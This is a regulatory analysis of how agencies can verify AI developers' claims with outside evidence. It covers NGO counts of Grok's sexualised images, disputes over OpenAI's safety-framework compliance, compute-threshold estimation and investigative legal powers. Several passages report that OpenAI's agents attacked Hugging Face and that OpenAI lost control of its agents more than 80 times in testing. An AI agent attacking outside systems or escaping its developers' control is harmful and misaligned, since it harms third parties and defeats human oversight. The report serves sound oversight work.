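Both totals are about 231 times the corresponding counts in the sample, so CCDH must have assumed roughly 4.62 million images altogether. This matches the rounded 4.6 million in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

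An agency can work out the sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from looking at only some of the images, without asking CCDH for anything. The 95% range is approximately:

share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ sample size)

The estimate for all sexualised images is 65%, plus or minus 0.7 percentage points, or between 2.97 and 3.03 million images. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so its range is proportionally much wider, at about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither total is precise enough to report to the last digit.

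The definition matters more than the sampling error. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that CCDH counted an image as sexual if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in a fluid meant to look sexual. That definition includes images of people who were not real or who had agreed, so three million is not a count of victims or of illegal images. Classification errors also have a larger effect on the count of sexualised images of children, because those images are rare. If the AI had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other images as a sexualised child, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes. An agency should ask whether a person checked all 101.

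The best check on CCDH's estimate came from the same New York Times article. Conger and colleagues found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. They ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, reviewed a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. CCDH covered slightly different dates and also counted men and children. Both estimates are in the millions, and a regulator needs little more than that to decide whether to open a case.

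*Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's report for another NGO, AI Forensics, examined 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and found that about 2% depicted people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times CCDH's 0.5%, but the two figures may not conflict, because Bouchaud's, as worded, covers any picture of a young person, sexual or not.

xAI and X did not respond to the Times. X had already limited image-making to paying users on 8 January, and on 14 January it stopped letting anyone use Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothing. By the time CCDH published its estimate on 22 January, Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations. TechSpot also lists France, Australia and Brazil, and AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) mentions several countries that banned Grok. CCDH's estimate therefore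 did not prompt the first inquiries, but it did give officials a measure of the scale. The House Judiciary Committee later included the Times article among the documents for a hearing on 4 February.

CCDH and the Times could count only what Grok had posted publicly. X's restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that takes down child abuse images, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

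### OpenAI's safety framework

The Midas Project, a small American watchdog, works mainly from documents. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an outsider can compare a company's framework with the safety report for each new model.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment", as quoted by The Decoder. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they are necessary only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s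 claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

In its safety report for the model, OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it. It also acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It reviewed internal use only afterwards, which it said would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in its explanation of the danger but does not make it a condition of the requirement, so the Midas Project seems to have the stronger argument on the text.

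The two sides largely agreed on the facts, most of which came from OpenAI's own documents. Whether those facts amounted to a breach was a legal question. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) covers a later analysis in which the Midas Project alleged at least three breaches in 2026. In May OpenAI had published a new framework, in which it promised to assign each model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied and pointed to its older framework, which it had used to assess the models. According to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess loss of control.

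California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists unfair-competition and nuisance law, not SB 53. The filing does not settle whether OpenAI broke its own framework in February or failed to publish the tiers it had promised.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

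NGOs can keep monitoring a company long after an official would have stopped investigating. SELC followed xAI from Memphis across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had installed more turbines for its second data centre. By April 2026 the NAACP was suing over 27 turbines there, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*. Such monitoring can be cheap. In an early funding application, The Midas Project reported that it had one full-time employee and had received less than $25,000, and it had already built a platform for monitoring AI safety changes. Public pressure can also work faster than a court, as when xAI removed turbines after SELC threatened to sue.

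An NGO cannot compel a company to hand over records, and it usually cannot see how a company uses its own unreleased models. OpenAI says that it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, days later. Nobody could have discovered the attack by reading OpenAI's safety reports. Outsiders also cannot count how often a company loses control of its agents during testing. The complaint alleges that OpenAI has since admitted to the California Attorney General that this happened more than 80 times in its own tests.

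Officials can struggle to get records too. California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Members of Congress also demanded records "to little avail", according to Mission Local. California's account is one side of a lawsuit, but if it is right, a subpoena is not always enough to get the records.

### Testing a report before relying on it

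A report with weak evidence can still be a good lead, but an agency should ask for the material behind it before using it as proof. The most developed standard for such material is the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2020. They wrote it for investigators of human rights abuses and international crimes, but most of its guidance applies equally well to a post on X.

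Suppose an investigator finds a sexualised image of an adult that Grok has posted. Following the Protocol, the investigator saves the web address, the page's source code, a capture of the whole page, and the image file with its metadata. The investigator also notes who collected the material and when, calculates a hash of each file, and stores the original. Analysts work on a copy. A log of everyone who handles the original forms the chain of custody. To judge whether the image is authentic, the investigator checks who posted it, whether the technical data are consistent, and whether the content fits what else is known about the event.

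This procedure needs changing for sexual images of children, because possessing copies of them is a crime in many countries. An NGO that finds such an image should report its web address to the police or an authorised hotline and keep only the log.

| Test | What to ask for | Where it would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible method | Instructions that another team could follow | CCDH's AI classification, including the exact definition |
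| Preserved originals | Unedited files with dates | OpenAI's framework as it stood when GPT-5.3-Codex came out |
| Chain of custody | A record of who handled each file | The thermal images from Memphis |
| Sampling error | The sample size, how the NGO chose it, and a range | The estimate of 23,338 images of children |
| Disclosed funding | The names of large donors | Any donor that competes with the company |
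| Right of reply | The company's answer, and whether it had time to give one | OpenAI's argument about long-range autonomy |

How much each test matters depends on the evidence. xAI has moved turbines since the Memphis flight, so nobody can repeat it, and an agency would need the raw thermal files with their times and locations. For the Midas Project's allegation, an agency can download the documents itself, but it should make sure they are the versions in force at the time. An agency could also draw a new sample to check CCDH's figure. However, *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X promised to remove posts with non-consensual nudity, and a sample drawn after the removals would give too low a figure. The agency should therefore ask early for CCDH's original list of web addresses.

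### Nuclear sites and landmines

Arms control has used outside reports for decades. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. NGOs study similar images. The Open Nuclear Network, for instance, found new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur test site.

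In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The group wanted to bring down the Iranian government, so its claim alone was weak evidence. The IAEA pressed Iran for an explanation, and in February 2003 its officials visited Natanz and saw an enrichment plant under construction. The agency used the group's claim to decide where to look, then relied on what its own officials saw.

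NGO reports have a larger role under the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, because the treaty created no permanent inspectorate and states report on themselves each year. Since 1999 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of NGOs, has published the Landmine Monitor, which compares those reports with its researchers' own findings. The Monitor has no legal force, but a public record can be hard for a government to ignore. In 2013, after outside reports of newly laid mines, Yemen acknowledged a violation during its 2011 uprising.

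An AI regulator with inspection powers is more like the IAEA. It can respond to an NGO's report by inspecting the site, so it has less excuse for treating the report as conclusive.

### Bias, money and lawsuits

Companies can fairly object that their critics are not neutral. SELC represents clients who are suing xAI, and both CCDH and the Midas Project campaign on the subjects they study. This bias affects what an NGO looks for and how it words its findings more than it affects a count of turbines. An agency also cannot estimate how common violations are from the number of reports, because NGOs seldom report compliance. Company documents are biased in the company's favor. After its two satellite studies, the Federation of American Scientists warned against relying only on official timelines, permits and company publications.

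Funding can create a conflict of interest even for a careful organisation. The Midas Project takes no direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, or from their leaders. This policy rules out the most obvious conflict but doesn't identify the project's funders. The *Donation refusal policy* of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, sets a more useful standard because the charity names everyone who gives more than £25,000 a year.

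Two sources can also be less independent than they look because they share a funder. Floodlight's journalists flew a drone with a thermal camera over Southaven and found more than a dozen unpermitted turbines running, which seems to support SELC's account. But the MacArthur Foundation funds both organisations. The drone footage is still new evidence, because the funding doesn't change what the camera recorded. An agency should still know about the connection before it counts Floodlight and SELC as independent sources.

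NGOs that need a company's cooperation have a further reason to be lenient toward it, as METR acknowledged after its work at OpenAI. SELC, CCDH and the Midas Project avoided this problem by using evidence that was visible from the air or already public. Companies can sometimes block that kind of research too. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says that X blocked the NGO AlgorithmWatch's research into sexualized images.

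Lawsuits are a more direct threat. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over how it collected data from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to the Midas Project and to Encode, another group that had campaigned for AI regulation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI demanded all of the Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups, apparently because it suspected that large competitors were behind its critics.

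OpenAI can reasonably ask who funds a critic, but that takes one question, which the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said he would happily have answered. Demanding every message could frighten off former employees, who are often the only people able to tell an NGO what happens inside a company. A regulator cannot prevent such demands, but it can copy an NGO's evidence as soon as a report arrives, so the evidence survives even if the NGO runs out of money defending itself.

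## Reaching a finding when records are missing

An official who has collected permits, invoices, electricity bills and an NGO's photographs still has to decide what conclusion they support. A finding usually depends on several pieces of evidence, each of which could have an innocent explanation.

### Combining clues

The standard way to combine clues uses odds, which compare the chance that a claim is false with the chance that it is true. A 10% chance that a declaration is false means odds of 1 to 9. Each clue has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the clue would be if the declaration were false than if it were true. Then:

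New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The following case is invented. A developer declares that it trained a model with less than 10^26 operations in a modest data centre. Judging by earlier declarations, the agency puts the chance that this one is false at 10%. It has three clues:

- **A permit.** The site's air-quality permit lists far more generators than the declared data centre would need. The agency thinks this would be true of 40% of developers with false declarations and 10% of honest ones, who might be planning to expand. The ratio is 4.
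- **A newsletter.** A trade newsletter reports that the site is three times the declared size. The agency would expect such a report in 30% of false cases and 10% of honest ones, a ratio of 3.
- **Job advertisements.** The developer was hiring engineers with experience of very large training runs, which the agency would expect in 60% of false cases and 30% of honest ones. The ratio is 2.

Multiplying 1/9 by 4, 3 and 2 gives odds of 24 to 9, or a probability of about 73%.

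An official then calls the newsletter and learns that its writer took the size of the site from the same permit. Once the agency has the permit, the article adds no evidence, because the writer would have published it whether the declaration was true or false. The agency now counts the permit and the article as one piece of evidence, with a ratio of 4. The odds fall to 8 to 9, and the probability to about 47%.

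Ten more articles based on that permit would leave the figure at 47%. An official who gave each of the ten a ratio of 3, without asking where they came from, would become more than 99.9% sure. Independence therefore matters more than the number of sources. Some of the six power estimates for Abilene shared an origin, so together they provided less evidence than six independent estimates would have. Analysts who never speak to one another can also make the same mistake if they share an assumption. That may be why the public estimates that Kaplan corrected were typically too high, since unrelated errors would have made some too high and others too low.

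Evidence in the developer's favour has a ratio below 1. Suppose the utility's meter shows no more electricity use than the declared work needed, and the agency would expect that reading in 75% of honest cases but only 15% of false ones. The ratio is one fifth, and the probability that the declaration is false drops from 47% to 15%. An agency that looks only for incriminating evidence will miss evidence that lowers this probability.

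The inputs to this calculation are rough, and the answer depends heavily on the starting probability. If all three original clues were independent, a starting probability of 2% would have led to a final probability of 33%, and a starting probability of 30% would have led to 91%. Officials should therefore write down the starting figure before they see the clues and show how the answer changes with it. Checking some declarations at random would give them a better starting figure next time, since declarations that drew complaints are not typical.

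### When the range crosses the threshold

An outside estimate of training compute comes with a range, and the range may include the legal limit. Epoch AI's margin for IT power is a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases. To estimate one model's compute from power, an agency that knows the type of chip also needs the share of chips that worked on the model, their utilisation and the training time. Suppose it knows each of those three with the same margin. If the four errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the combined margin is a factor of 1.4^√4, or about 2. Multiplying the four factors would give 3.8, which overstates the likely error.

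If the 80% range extends a factor of 2 either side of a central estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, it runs from 7.5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, which includes California's threshold of 10^26. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the model passed the threshold is about 77%. Reporting that probability is more honest than reporting only that the model was "above the threshold".

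Whether 77% is enough depends on what the agency wants to do. It should act when the probability is higher than:

harm of acting wrongly ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + harm of wrongly doing nothing)

Questioning a company needlessly takes up an afternoon of its time. If ignoring a false declaration is nine times as harmful as that, the agency should question the company whenever the probability that its declaration is false is above 10%. Before fining a company, the agency needs a 95% probability of guilt if fining an innocent company is 19 times as harmful as letting a guilty one off. The percentages below are illustrative and are not legal standards, and the last column assumes the same factor of 2.

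| Action | Probability needed | Lowest central estimate that would justify it (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | 10% | 5 × 10^25 |
| Demand records | 25% | 7 × 10^25 |
| Inspect the site | 50% | 10^26 |
| Impose a penalty | 95% | 2.4 × 10^26 |

By this scale, the invented case justified an inspection at 73% but only a demand for records at 47%, so the call to the newsletter changed the agency's next step. A high estimate alone would not justify a penalty, because passing the threshold is legal. The agency would also have to show that the developer made a false declaration or ignored the duties that come with passing it.

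Asking questions takes little effort and sometimes yields useful information. Willison (2025) reproduces a note by the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Anthropic contacted after he published a piece on its models. The company told Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The two statements are consistent, since a run of 10^26 operations would have cost more at 2024 rental prices. But both came from Anthropic, so they count as one source. More recently, in a reply to backslashN, Nesov read Kaplan's statement as consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. An agency could reasonably ask Anthropic about those models on that basis, but it could do little else.

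### Reconstructing income in US tax cases

US tax prosecutors often have to prove income without reliable books. In the "net worth" method, they work out what a taxpayer owned at the start and end of a year, add living expenses to the increase, and compare the total with the income on the tax return. They presume a large excess is undeclared income, reasoning that most wealth comes from a taxable source and that a taxpayer with another source can explain it.

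The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holland v. United States* (1954). By the government's count, Marion Holland and his wife were worth about $19,000 at the start of 1946. They bought a hotel, and over three years they reported $31,000 in taxable income while their net worth rose by $113,000. The Hollands replied that they had already owned $113,000 in cash before then. Investigators found that the couple had once lost their furniture over an unpaid balance of $92.20, and that Mr Holland's tax returns back to 1913 showed too little income to save such a sum. The jury convicted the couple of tax evasion for 1948, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

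The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless called the method "so fraught with danger for the innocent" that courts must examine its use closely. It required the government to establish the opening net worth with reasonable certainty. The government must also follow up any explanation that it can reasonably check, or the judge may treat the explanation as true. Finally, it needs evidence of a likely taxable source, which in this case was the hotel. The hotel's reported profits had fallen to about a quarter of the previous owner's, and the Hollands had destroyed its cash register tapes. The Court added in *United States v. Massei* (1958) that the government doesn't need to show a likely source if it rules out every nontaxable one.

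An understatement of income does not by itself prove that the taxpayer meant to cheat, and the government must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the tax authority's figure stands unless the taxpayer disproves it.

Compute accounting applies much the same method to chips. The opening count matters as much as the Hollands' opening net worth, because a training run on uncounted chips could go undetected.

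A gap between the available and the declared chip-hours can have many innocent explanations. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act let developers leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments whose results they discard, the training of a "teacher" model for distillation, and calculations that chips repeat to save memory. All of these use chip-hours, so there could be a large gap even if the declaration is accurate. Following *Holland*, the agency would need some sign of a likely training run, such as weeks of steady power use, and would have to check the developer's explanation. It would also have to tie the gap to a particular model, as tax prosecutors have to tie hidden income to a particular year.

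### "Facts available" in anti-dumping cases

Dumping means exporting goods for less than their normal price, usually the price in the exporter's home market. To measure it, the importing country's officials need the exporter's own prices and costs, but they cannot easily compel a foreign company to provide them. The WTO's *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI* therefore allows them to decide on the "facts available" when a company refuses access to necessary information, does not provide it in reasonable time or significantly impedes the investigation. Those facts may include the ones in the original complaint, which the exporter's competitors wrote. If the complaint alleges that prices are 60% too low and the exporter never answers, the exporter could face a duty based on that allegation.

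Under the treaty, a company that withholds information may get a worse result than one that cooperates, but it is not presumed to be dumping. US practice, which China has challenged at the WTO, goes further by letting officials choose among the available facts in a way that counts against a company that has not cooperated to the best of its ability.

An exporter can avoid this by answering, even imperfectly. Officials must specify what they need, and if the company has done its best, they may not disregard its information merely because it is incomplete. If they reject evidence, they must give reasons and let the company explain. They should treat a competitor's figures with special care and, where practical, check them against independent sources. Governments can enforce these limits through WTO panels. *China antidumping and countervailing duty measures on broiler products* describes a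 panel that ruled against China over, among other things, a "facts available" rate for US chicken exporters that had no individual rate.

### Conservative estimates of emissions

Under EU emissions trading, power stations and factories report their greenhouse gas emissions each year and surrender one allowance per tonne. If an operator misses the deadline, or its report is unverified or breaks the rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) requires the national authority to make a "conservative" estimate of its emissions. The authority assumes that emissions were near the top of the plausible range, but it does not assume that the operator cheated.

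The European Commission's *Making conservative estimates for emissions in accordance with Article 70* (2013) treats an estimate as conservative if it would be at or above the true figure 95% of the time. The guidance is non-binding and covers an earlier version of the rules. The authority first limits the estimate to the part of the plant with missing data. It then asks the operator for substitute data, such as readings from another meter, and considers a site visit. If good data exist and the operator only forgot to send the report, the authority adds nothing to the figure.

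When the authority has to infer the missing figure from a related measurement, it adds two standard deviations to its best estimate. If that estimate is 1,000 tonnes with a standard deviation of 40, the operator would owe allowances for 1,080 tonnes. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true figure would exceed this only about 2% of the time, so the formula is stricter than the 95% target. The guidance rejects a fixed margin, such as 5%, because the same percentage can be too large for one gap and too small for another.

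The operator can lower the estimate by producing better data. In *Nordzucker* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice also held that the automatic fine for surrendering too few allowances does not apply to an operator that relied on a verified report that later proved to have understated its emissions. For fuel suppliers covered by a newer part of the system, an article reproduced by Better Regulation also requires the authority to consider costs that suppliers would pass on to consumers.

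### Whether such presumptions would suit AI

EU law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, though its provider can contest this (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). That presumption starts from a known amount of compute. Reaching a finding is harder when a developer cannot or will not show how much it used.

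If an agency borrowed the 95% rule from emissions trading, it would multiply a compute estimate accurate to within a factor of 2 by 2.4. Any model estimated at more than 4.1 × 10^25 operations would then count as above 10^26 until its developer proved otherwise. A developer with logs accurate to 10% could show that its model was below 10^26 if the logged total was no more than about 9 × 10^25. Developers with models between those two figures would have a strong reason to keep good logs.

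But many of the models covered by the presumption would be below the threshold. At a central estimate of 5 × 10^25, the chance of having passed it is 10%. An overestimate also has more serious consequences than in emissions trading, where an estimate 8% too high means buying 8% more allowances. With a compute threshold, a small overestimate can bring a full set of duties. The presumption is therefore a reasonable ground for requiring records or a safety test, but much too weak for a fine.

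Presuming that a model with missing records took more than 10^26 operations also would not deter the developers with most to hide. A company whose model took 5 × 10^26 operations loses nothing from that presumption. The law would need a separate penalty for failing to keep required records. That failure is also much easier to prove, because the agency only has to show that the developer had a duty to keep a file and cannot produce it.

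The cost of compute gives small firms some protection, as Heim and Koessler noted, though less at the EU's lower threshold. But outside estimates are less accurate for small sites, so a 95% rule would add a larger safety margin to small firms' estimates. If the agency knew a firm's compute only within a factor of 3, it would multiply the central figure by about 4.1, and the rule would cover models estimated at only 2.4 × 10^25. A firm that built on another developer's open-weight model might be unable to get the original training logs. The anti-dumping test of whether a company did its best would suit such firms, especially if the agency also accepted cloud invoices as proof of an upper limit.

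Developers who report uncertainty honestly are harder to protect. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty in their estimates. If an agency always used the top of the declared range, developers would soon declare narrow ranges. The agency could instead use the central figure to decide which duties apply and the width of the range to decide whom to audit. It would penalise a developer only if an audit found that the range was unjustifiably narrow.

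Missing records are a poor basis for presumptions about deployment and end use, because these records are often missing for good privacy reasons. If a hospital group's supplier keeps no transcripts, for example, that is no reason to presume that the group uses AI to rank patients.

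## Legal powers to collect evidence

An agency needs presumptions less often if it has the legal power to collect evidence itself. These powers range from photographing a site to ordering a model off the market. More intrusive powers usually require more justification, so an investigation normally starts near the top of this table.

| Power | United States | European Union | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
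| Observe a site | Lawful from public airspace | Lawful as part of monitoring compliance | Shows capacity better than use |
| Obtain other firms' records | Subpoena, usually without a warrant | Compulsory under the Digital Services Act, voluntary under the AI Act | Detailed cloud records |
| Compel answers | Federal Trade Commission, export-control officials, state attorneys general | Article 91 of the AI Act | No general US duty to report training compute |
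| Test the model | By agreement, or as an ordinary customer | Article 92 | No US law written to compel access |
| Enter premises | Consent or a warrant, with few exceptions | Possible for AI products and large platforms, but not for model developers as such | No inspection law for AI data centres |
| Suspend | Export controls and court orders | Article 93 | Use inside the company |

### Watching from outside

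The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, so officials often need a judge's warrant, but not for activities that the courts do not consider searches. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), Dow had refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency inspect its 2,000-acre plant in Michigan a second time. Instead of asking for a warrant, the agency hired a commercial photographer, who photographed the plant from an aircraft flying as low as 1,200 feet. When enlarged, the pictures could show wires half an inch thick. The Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that this was not a search, because the aircraft was in public airspace and the camera was an ordinary map-making camera.

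Dow also objected that the pictures exposed its trade secrets, and that a competitor who took them might have broken state law. The Court replied that the law on unfair competition does not set the limits of the Fourth Amendment. A court would probably reject the same objection from a data centre's owner about the layout of its cooling equipment.

The Court did suggest that officials might need a warrant to use equipment "not generally available to the public, such as satellite technology". Anyone can now buy satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels, so this reservation probably no longer applies to commercial images, though it might still apply to images from spy satellites.

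In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house from a parked car and saw that part of it was unusually hot, which suggested lamps for growing cannabis. The Court ruled, again by five to four, that they had needed a warrant because the device was not in general public use and revealed details of a home that the agents could otherwise have learned only by going inside. The majority treated Dow's plant differently because it was not a home. A thermal survey of a data centre is therefore probably lawful without a warrant, although *Kyllo* did not decide the point.

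The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private groups, so the Southern Environmental Law Center needed no warrant to photograph xAI's turbines from the air. An agency can use pictures that such a group volunteers. If officials had asked for the flight, a court might treat the group as their agent and apply the Fourth Amendment's limits to it.

Article 89 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to take the actions necessary to monitor developers. EU energy law also requires most data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report that power and their energy use each year. Operators supply the figures, and the public sees only combined totals, but an official with access to the individual reports could compare them with satellite estimates. Photographs of a building raise few privacy problems if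 nobody in them is identifiable.

### Records held by other firms

US officials can usually get business records from a third party without a warrant. In the leading case, *United States v. Miller* (1976), Treasury agents subpoenaed Miller's records from two banks. The Supreme Court held that Miller could not object under the Fourth Amendment, because the records belonged to the banks and he had chosen to give them the information. The same reasoning should cover a chip seller's invoices, a utility's meter readings and a lender's list of pledged chips. Congress later restricted federal access to bank records, but the restrictions protect only individuals and small partnerships.

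In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court decided that investigators should have had a warrant to obtain 127 days of location data (12,898 recorded positions) from Carpenter's mobile phone company. It reasoned that the data gave a detailed history of a person's movements and that nobody can easily avoid creating such data. The Court called this limit narrow and left *Miller* in place. A data centre's electricity use is much more like a bank record than a record of someone's movements. Users' conversations with a chatbot are more private than either, so officials should expect to need a warrant for them.

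The Stored Communications Act also limits what a cloud company that serves the public may tell the government about a customer. An agency can issue an administrative subpoena without a judge to obtain the customer's name, means of payment, and length and type of service. More detailed records generally require a court order available only in criminal investigations, unless the customer consents. A civil regulator might therefore learn that a developer rented AI chips from March to June, but not how many chip-hours it used each day. Legislators could solve this by requiring large developers to consent in advance.

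State officials also have trouble getting records held outside their state. California's attorney general can't simply enforce a subpoena against a utility in Tennessee, and would normally need help from a Tennessee court.

The EU's main gap is that Article 91 of the AI Act allows the Commission to demand information only from "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned", and not from the provider's landlord, cloud company or chip supplier. Under Article 67 of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the Commission can also question other businesses that may reasonably know something about a suspected breach. A similar clause in the AI Act would let officials obtain much of the evidence they need to check training compute.

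Article 89 gives downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, a right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. They must describe the facts, identify the rules they think the developer broke and give their reasons. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a dedicated, confidential channel for these complaints, as well as a general complaint tool and a whistleblower tool.

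A downstream provider might notice that a model had changed without warning, or that the developer had not supplied required documents, but the provider would seldom know how much compute went into the model. It may also hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on, and confidentiality helps only if the developer cannot guess who complained.

### Questions for the developer

No US federal agency has a general power to demand an AI developer's records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, comes closest. Its civil investigative demands can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony about a suspected violation. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets it question companies it does not suspect of a violation. In January 2024 it used section 6(b) to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about deals between AI developers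 and cloud providers. Those deals include the kind of contracts an agency would need to check a developer's compute.

If a company refuses a demand, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Under the lenient test in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too vague, and the information must be reasonably relevant. But the FTC does not enforce compute thresholds, and the FTC Act does not require companies to declare large training runs. The agency could still act on a false compute figure if, for example, a company had used it to mislead customers.

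BIS, the export-control agency, can subpoena records and testimony, and exporters generally have to keep their paperwork for five years. BIS could use these powers to find out who bought chips that went to a data centre in Malaysia. They are much less useful for checking a model that an American company trained on chips that never left the United States.

Federal officials briefly had a more direct source of evidence. The executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. In September 2024 BIS proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order before BIS finalised the rule.

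State laws fill part of the gap. Under California's SB 53, the largest developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They don't have to report a model's training compute, even though the law applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An official who suspects that a company has wrongly treated itself as exempt therefore has to start from outside evidence or a subpoena.

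SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they have to justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general therefore knows that a complete version exists and can demand it. But the company may not hand it over promptly, given California's complaint about OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's 72-hour deadline is more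 useful for collecting evidence than a 15-day deadline would be, because logs and temporary files may not survive that long.

Companies often object that their answers to the government contain trade secrets. US law generally treats this as a reason to restrict publication, but seldom as a reason to withhold the answers. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a dispute over pesticide test data, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret is property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses one after promising to keep it confidential. An agency can therefore collect a developer's training logs, but it should decide who may see them before requesting them.

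The EU's power to demand documents is much better suited to checking compute thresholds. Developers of the most advanced models have to record the compute, training time and energy used for each one, and under Article 91 the Commission can ask for that record and any further information it needs to assess compliance. An official could get most of the inputs to both compute formulas in one request. The request has to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fine for a false or incomplete answer. Lawyers may reply for a company, but the company remains responsible if the reply is misleading. A lawyers' letter saying that a model is below the threshold is still a developer record, but if it is sent in answer to a formal request, the company could be fined if it is false.

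Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing information or access. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for these refusals. That figure seems to have been taken by mistake from Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities. If Anthropic earned revenue for a full year at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, 3% of its turnover would be about $2 billion, nearly 30 times the 2024 cost of renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations.

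The scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. It may do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground covers an undeclared model trained with more than 10^25 operations, so an outside estimate of training compute like those Epoch AI publishes could be the basis for an alert.

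The panel needs a simple majority to issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer if a third of its members agree. The Commission does not have to act on an alert or a request, but an alert from independent experts would be hard to ignore.

### The first European requests

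The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It had spent the previous year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. It says these remain its "first tool of choice", and it reserves formal powers for cases they do not settle.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

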